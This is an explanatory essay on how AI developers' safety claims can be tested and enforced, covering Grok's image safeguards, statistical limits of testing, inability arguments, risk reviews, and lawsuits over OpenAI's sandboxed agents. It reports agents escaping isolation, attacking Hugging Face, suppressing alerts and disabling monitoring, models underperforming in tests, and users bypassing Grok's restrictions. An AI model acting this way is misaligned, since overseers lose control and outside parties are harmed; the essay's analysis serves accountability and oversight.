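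Whether they also show that X's claim was false depends on what the claim covered. X's changes blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X, with further restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". Reuters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing sexualised images in such large numbers, but its reporters obtained them from the chatbot. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could avoid the restrictions by using Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. X could therefore say that it had largely kept its promise about public posts, but anyone who took "Grok" to mean the whole product would have been misled.

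A journalist at Euronews Next tried one prompt on January 20, and Grok refused, adding that "You cannot reliably generate naked or half-naked images through Grok right now". A day earlier, AI Forensics had analysed 2,000 conversations and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some of that may have been within xAI's rules, since Grok has a "spicy mode" for adult content. One refusal is very weak evidence that a model cannot do something, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weaker still, because the model can generate that description whether or not it is true.

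### Musk's "literally zero"

On the day of X's announcement, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The best public evidence on images of children comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, which took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The New York Times reported that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the CCDH estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000.

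A random sample of this size is fairly precise. Allowing only for sampling error, the number of sexualised images of children would be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definitions are a bigger problem. The CCDH counted pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or sexual positions as sexualised, so its estimate doesn't show how many of the children were naked and doesn't contradict Musk's sentence. The CCDH relied on AI to help classify the images, and even people find it hard to judge age from an altered photograph. It also did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so an adult's picture of themselves in a bikini would count in the same way as one made by a stranger. The sample also excludes everything that users made privately.

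The New York Times separately analysed 525,000 images, using one AI model to find pictures of women and another to decide which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, close to the CCDH's figure of almost two million in 11 days, which The Independent reported. The similarity makes a large error unlikely, although both groups used AI to classify the images and could have made some of the same mistakes.

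Even if the CCDH had searched its sample for naked images of minors and found none, that would not have established "literally zero", because there could still have been hundreds outside the sample.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a test that found nothing. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests. The chance that it handles *n* random, independent requests without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

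(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a chatbot gives acceptable answers to all of 100 random questions, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%. At any higher rate, it would answer all 100 acceptably less than one time in 20.

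For the CCDH's sample, the limit would be 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. Even if the sample had contained no naked images of minors, there could have been as many as 690 among the 4.6 million. Establishing that there were none would have required checking every image. Random trials can never bring the limit down to zero, so they cannot prove an absolute claim such as IntelliVision's "zero" bias.

The rule also gives the number of tests a company needs before it advertises a low error rate. It needs about 300 outputs without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and about 300,000 to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. If one output fails in the larger test, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

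### Pieces Technologies and 1 error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 per 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same limit. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), these and similar claims led four major Texas hospitals to give Pieces their patients' data to produce the summaries. Doctors and nurses were meant to rely on the summaries when treating patients.

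The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces settled in September 2024, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately.

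The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its figures mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also has to tell customers about its products' known risks and limitations. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces says the attorney general can cancel it after one year if the company asks.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. It had enough summaries, having announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million. But if a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's records, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

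Even that assumes reviewers catch every severe hallucination. One may be a plausible sentence about a drug the patient never took, which a tired reviewer can easily miss. If reviewers catch only half of such errors, the company has to check twice as many summaries to support the same claim. It can measure the share they catch by adding false statements to the summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

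The settlement was right to call for an explanation of the figures, because "1 per 100,000" does not specify 100,000 of what. If a summary contains 20 statements, one error per 100,000 statements is one error in every 5,000 summaries. It is also unclear whether the rate describes the software alone. Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* notes that Pieces advertised "board-certified clinician oversight" as a way to reduce hallucinations. If clinicians corrected some summaries before anyone counted the errors, the rate would describe the software and the clinicians together. Presto's automation rates similarly left out the workers abroad.

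### Deliberate misuse is not random

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a random sample of the requests the system will later receive. Tests on hospital summaries can come reasonably close to this, although results from four hospitals might not apply to a fifth that keeps its records differently. Testers also have to restart the count after a major software update.

The assumption fails completely when misuse is deliberate. People who want forbidden output rephrase a request until something works, rather than sending requests at random, and then they may tell others. Suppose an odd sentence always makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards, but ordinary users would type it only once in ten billion requests. A company that tested 300,000 random requests would almost certainly find no failures. It could truthfully claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests led to a failure,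 yet anyone who knew the sentence would succeed every time.

Companies therefore also hire people to attack their systems, which is called red teaming. If a red team finds no failures, that shows only that these people, with their skills and in the time they had, found none. It doesn't establish a failure rate. A company that publishes such a result should say how many people tried, for how long and with what access, so that readers can compare their effort with that of a determined attacker. In Grok's case, the reporters succeeded simply by asking, which makes the result more damaging than a success by expert hackers would have been.

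### How an inability argument works

A capability claim covers the best result anyone could get from a model, including someone who has removed its filters or given it better tools. A developer makes an inability argument to show that a model is too weak to cause a certain harm. This is often part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

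The first is a set of proxy tasks. A developer can't have a model attack a real power station, so it chooses safer, easier tasks that use the same skills, such as breaking into a single, deliberately weak computer. If the model can't do that, it presumably can't run a month-long campaign against well-defended computers. If the model succeeds, the developer can't use this test to rule out the real attack, though that attack may still be too hard for the model.

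Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. They turn off the filters, provide useful software, write careful instructions and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They should also allow many attempts. By the exact version of the rule of three, a model that fails a task 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 14%. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a serious concern for hacking, because an attacker knows immediately which attempt worked.

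Finally, the developer has to leave a margin for later improvement, because users may find better methods after release. Suppose the developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete half the proxy tasks, and expects new tools to raise the model's score by up to 20 percentage points before the next round of tests. The model would then have to score below 30% today. The 20-point margin is largely a guess, and outsiders can reasonably dispute it.

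Even thorough testing sets only a lower limit on what a model can do, because testers measure only what they managed to get out of it. Models may also recognise tests or underperform in them. But inability arguments have the advantage that an outsider can sometimes refute them without seeing the developer's records, by getting the same model to complete a task that the company claims it can't.

### A trial with 153 novices

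A developer could also test whether people using its model achieve more than people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

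Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A company couldn't conclude from this that AI doesn't help novices, because the ratio of the two success rates, 0.79, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, which would have raised the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%.

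The trial was less informative than planned because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. With the low success rate they observed, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. The researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated a ratio of 1.42 in the AI group's favor for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect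 was positive. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result.

These results support the limited claim that models from mid-2025 did not make novices several times more successful at a typical task of this kind, but not the claim that the models gave no help. They also provide little evidence about experts, or about novices who are better at using AI. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers removed the filters but did not otherwise attempt the strongest elicitation, which an inability argument relies on. They warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating "worst-case frontier risk".

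The result also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on computers. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a much clearer benefit than in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that written questions may miss the practical skills that laboratory work requires, such as keeping samples sterile. Computer tasks are the more cautious basis for claiming that a model cannot help, because a model that gives no help with them probably won't help in a laboratory either. If a model does help with them, it may still be no help in a laboratory.

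The trial is also out of date as evidence about current models. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the full reply.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In September 2026, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, the company was already treating that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one.

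Once a model reaches the lower threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to help with known weapons. It has to rely on safeguards such as classifiers, which can fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just disclosed a gap in its classifiers that lasted 11 months, and had revised its earlier assessment of this risk for the worse.

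The claim about novel weapons still depends on the model's inability, and it is particularly hard to test. Testers can compare a model's instructions for a known procedure with ones that work, but they have no such reference for a weapon that nobody has made, and nobody can safely make it to find out. The developer has to test the model on related problems instead and ask experts whether its ideas seem promising. The conclusion is therefore a judgement, and two careful groups of experts might disagree about it.

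In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. This is a good objection to the margin in an inability argument, because a margin works only if capabilities improve gradually enough for one model's results to give some warning about the next. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its assessment of misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

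The thresholds can also change. The same report, published in August, covers updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. Anthropic's judgements from different months are comparable only if "not crossed" refers to the same threshold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

In the August report, Anthropic also argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, having previously rated it "very low". Part of its case was an inability argument, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do something harmful without being caught. It added that severe misalignment of a kind it didn't know about was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds.

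METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

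So METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. How long the conclusion holds depends on why the model is safe. Reliably good aims could keep a model safe as it became more capable. If it is safe only because it is weak, its successors will at some point be capable enough to be unsafe, so anyone relying on that argument has to repeat the tests with every major model.

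The review was "relatively lightweight", and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says the company's comments did not change its conclusions.

METR's own tests show that evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to support an inability argument. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still believed that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task, and Anthropic had shared a little further evidence. That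 judgement seems sensible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a failed proxy task would be, because a model can make such mistakes and still complete a project.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also disputed Anthropic's claims about automating research. It found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. Even with that data, the reviewers did not settle whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though they thought it "plausible".

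Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on tests of alignment. The first problem is easier to fix. Before testing a model, a developer could publish the proxy tasks or a cryptographic commitment to them, the tools and number of attempts it will allow, and the score at which it will withdraw the claim. An outside tester could then refute the claim by getting a higher score from the same model.

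## Can a developer be punished for false assurances about safety?

A developer that wrongly says its model is too weak to be dangerous, or that its tests are sealed off from the outside world, may now face a fine in California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans some false statements about catastrophic risk. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its assurances about testing, it used two much older laws, one on unfair business practices and one on public nuisances.

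### What SB 53 bans

SB 53 covers frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misstating how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

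SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company that falsely said its chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would probably not violate SB 53, even if someone died.

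The ban on misstating compliance also covers statements about models that the developer uses only internally, because a framework has to address the risks of those models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. If a large developer promised in its framework to monitor internal tests and then falsely said it was doing so, it could be liable.

Fines depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good faith. For a company worth $850 billion, a $1 million fine is like a one-dollar fine for a person worth $850,000. A court's finding that a developer had lied about safety would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

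According to another analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53's fine applies to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the bill sets no fine for it.

### When a developer is sincerely wrong

Suppose a developer says that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack by itself, and honestly believes it, but the model later does so. Sincerity alone would not protect the company, because its belief must also have been reasonable. If the developer had only asked the model a few questions and taken its refusals as proof that it lacked the ability, a court could easily find the belief unreasonable. If it had tried seriously to elicit the ability, allowed for the possibility that better tools would make the model more capable, and invited outsiders to test it, it would have a good defence even though it was wrong.

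Under SB 53, the state must show that a statement was false or misleading before its reasonableness matters, whereas the FTC can act against an unsupported claim even if it is true. If the claim is about what a model can't do, the state may have to wait until the model does it. The truthfulness rule also doesn't specify whether the state must prove that a statement was unreasonable or the developer must prove that it was reasonable, which could decide a close case.

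A dispute from February 2026 comes close to this situation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that at that level, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

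OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, disagreed, saying the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

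OpenAI's defence therefore rested on its claims that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" in proxy evaluations and that its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project also pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

If the model turned out to have the ability, OpenAI could probably show good faith, since it had run tests and published its reasoning. It would be harder to show that its claim was reasonable. A company that knows its test is only a proxy has grounds to say "our proxy tests did not find this ability", but much weaker grounds to say "the model lacks this ability" and drop a safeguard on that basis. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

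The dispute also shows a weakness in letting developers write the rules they must follow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires a company, at minimum, to adopt a safety plan of its choice and communicate honestly about it. Like securities law, this gives companies a reason to be vague, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend an imprecise plan.

A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* made a related objection, that the truthfulness rule gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but less of a problem for formal documents, because a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the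 full text for five years. An investigator could then compare what the company published with what it knew.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. It also lets the state's attorney general seek penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher limit could matter because companies tend to repeat their assurances. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it would not cover anything OpenAI said before its models attacked another company in July 2026.

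### What OpenAI allegedly promised

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In the complaint's introduction, the state says OpenAI gave assurances that it conducted its experimental testing "under strict control and with constant oversight" and that it tested models in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, that were "sufficiently fortified to prevent the models from breaking out". These are the state's paraphrases, not quotations from OpenAI. OpenAI's exact wording matters because saying that it tests models in sandboxes only describes its method, without promising that the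 sandboxes will prevent escapes.

The state contrasts these assurances with the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. That made the sandbox much more important, since little else kept the models from reaching other people's computers.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face with METR, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate them fully from one another, and its controls were supposed to keep them off the internet. But roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face.

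"Isolated" described what OpenAI intended, but OpenAI had not confirmed that the isolation worked in practice. The design itself allowed exceptions because the agents needed some shared internal services for their work.

### Who knew about the escapes, and when

OpenAI had warning signs well before July. The company says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May, one of its internal teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after heavy agent activity crashed an internal service, its security staff opened an incident. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

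This casts doubt on the promise of "constant oversight". Somebody at OpenAI was watching, but either what they saw did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests, or those people did not understand it. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If the state can prove that, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack took it by surprise.

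The complaint and OpenAI's published account differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. In OpenAI's published account, its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company then notified Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, without naming OpenAI, so both accounts may be partly right. The companies' emails and alert logs should settle the matter. In both accounts, the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

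The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control or give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and some of the incidents may have been minor. But if OpenAI promised that its sandboxes prevented escapes, the state would need only one earlier escape that the company knew about.

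California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) notes that Bonta's office had announced its investigation only in September, so the dispute was still recent. Still, Redwood Research says OpenAI gave it and METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI gave researchers it had invited far more than it gave the state.

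### Why California used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, which lets the state sue over violations of other laws.

The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge statements about any subject, whereas under SB 53 OpenAI could argue that a remark about sandboxes had nothing to do with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and sincere belief is no defence. Fines are limited to $2,500 per violation, but courts decide how to count violations. If a court counted each misled customer separately, the fines for 400 customers could match SB 53's maximum for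 one violation.

The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. Even if OpenAI convinced a judge that its assurances were too vague to be false, the state could still argue that the tests themselves were dangerous. But nuisance law developed around hazards like polluted water and blocked roads, and a court may hesitate to apply it to an experiment that went wrong inside a company's computers.

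SB 53's duty to report incidents would probably not have helped much either. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has alleged that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The state might therefore never have learned of most of the 80 incidents through SB 53.

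The public would have learned even less. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack, and legislators had removed risk assessments of internal models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements. Developers send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, so outsiders had little except the company's assurances about a model like this one.

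### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

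OpenAI is right that other developers have this problem too. Four non-profits sued it along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving several developers' agents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government healthcare database. But sharing the problem with other developers is a weak defense against a charge of deception. If every developer's agents sometimes escape, a developer that promised secure sandboxes had more reason to word the promise carefully.

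In August OpenAI said it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over its models' weights. It had also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It promised to use much more computing power to monitor models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under a revised response plan, staff will escalate alerts faster and pause certain activity if they can't quickly work out what an alert means. This last change most directly addresses what went wrong between May and July.

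These changes are also new assurances that outsiders can't easily check. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but both findings weaken any promise that relies mainly on monitoring.

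Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. If so, developers should not promise containment. They could instead state what their sandboxes block, how they test them, and how many escapes they have found in how many runs.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on June 1, over assurances about ChatGPT, a product that people use every day. Florida's *Complaint* relies on similar legal theories, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. It alleges that ChatGPT caused several harms, including encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over the chatbot, according to Boone. OpenAI has responded that it built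 protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely marketed ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable. Its examples include a statement that safety is "core to our mission", a LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers "safe by default", and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or look after someone's health but do not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

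Some of the evidence fits these claims poorly. Florida cites a study in which chatbots, including ChatGPT, misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. But the study covers several companies' products and only one kind of question, and it measures accuracy, not safety. Florida also quotes bizarre statements from a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which show that the chatbot can produce such statements but not how often it does. Nobody denies that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so Florida has to show that the advertisements led reasonable people to expect otherwise. Its best argument may be that the advertisements left out a warning, since an advertisement about healthcare seems a natural place for one.

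Florida has one practical advantage over California because its experts can open ChatGPT accounts and test the product, whereas the facts about OpenAI's sandboxes are in records that OpenAI holds.

### Which assurances a court could find false

A court can more easily find an assurance false if it describes something that either happened or didn't. The table compares assurances from the three disputes.

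| Assurance | What could show that it was false | Prospects in court | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests its models with "constant oversight" | Gaps in monitoring, or warnings that nobody followed up | Good, if OpenAI used words this strong | California Attorney General |
| Its sandboxes are strong enough to prevent escapes | An earlier escape | Good, on the same condition | California Attorney General |
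| GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy tests | Records of those tests | Good, but only for what happened in the tests | Nolan |
| ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" | New teenage accounts with the protections off | Good for the settings, weaker for whether they keep anyone safe | Florida |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts" | Poor results on expert tasks | Weak, since few people would take it literally | Florida |
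| Safety is "core to our mission" | Internal messages showing that the company didn't mean it | Very weak | Florida |

General assurances can sometimes be more than puffery. If a company repeats the word "safe" across a campaign aimed at parents, a judge could decide that it implies somebody has tested the product on teenagers. But the state would then have to prove what parents understood by the word before it could prove the claim false.

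Much will depend on when OpenAI gave each specific assurance. If it said in April that its sandboxes kept models contained, it may have had good reason to think so, but by June one of its own teams had already seen agents on the internet.

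## Can a developer verify that its model is not used for banned purposes?

California can learn how OpenAI tested its models by obtaining OpenAI's records. But a developer's records may not show whether its claim that nobody uses its model for mass surveillance is true, because often only the customer knows why it asked a question and what it did with the reply.

A developer may know even less about a military customer. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with AWS and the data analysis company Palantir. The two companies ran the platforms that hosted it, according to Fortune (2026). Few outsiders may enter those networks. Customers can also run software on their own machines, and that software may send its maker no information.

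### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft employees and members of the public raised concerns that the Israeli military was using the company's technology to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) replied on May 15 that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm. After interviews with dozens of employees, it said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its AI or Azure cloud service to target or harm people there, and no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

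Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Readers could easily have inferred from this that Microsoft did know what the ministry was doing on Azure.

On August 6 The Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli army unit similar to the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but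 the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and on August 15 it announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25 its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. The Israeli army had told the journalists that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which seems inconsistent with Microsoft's findings.

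The new evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and nobody opened the ministry's files. Many of the business records must have existed in May, so the main change was probably that the reviewers now had a precise allegation to check, about one unit, one kind of data and one country. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The question had also shifted from whether anyone had used Azure to harm people to whether anyone had used it for mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance even if nobody is harmed.

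Some Microsoft staff may have known more than headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* mentions a claim that the subsidiary's managers were not fully transparent about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

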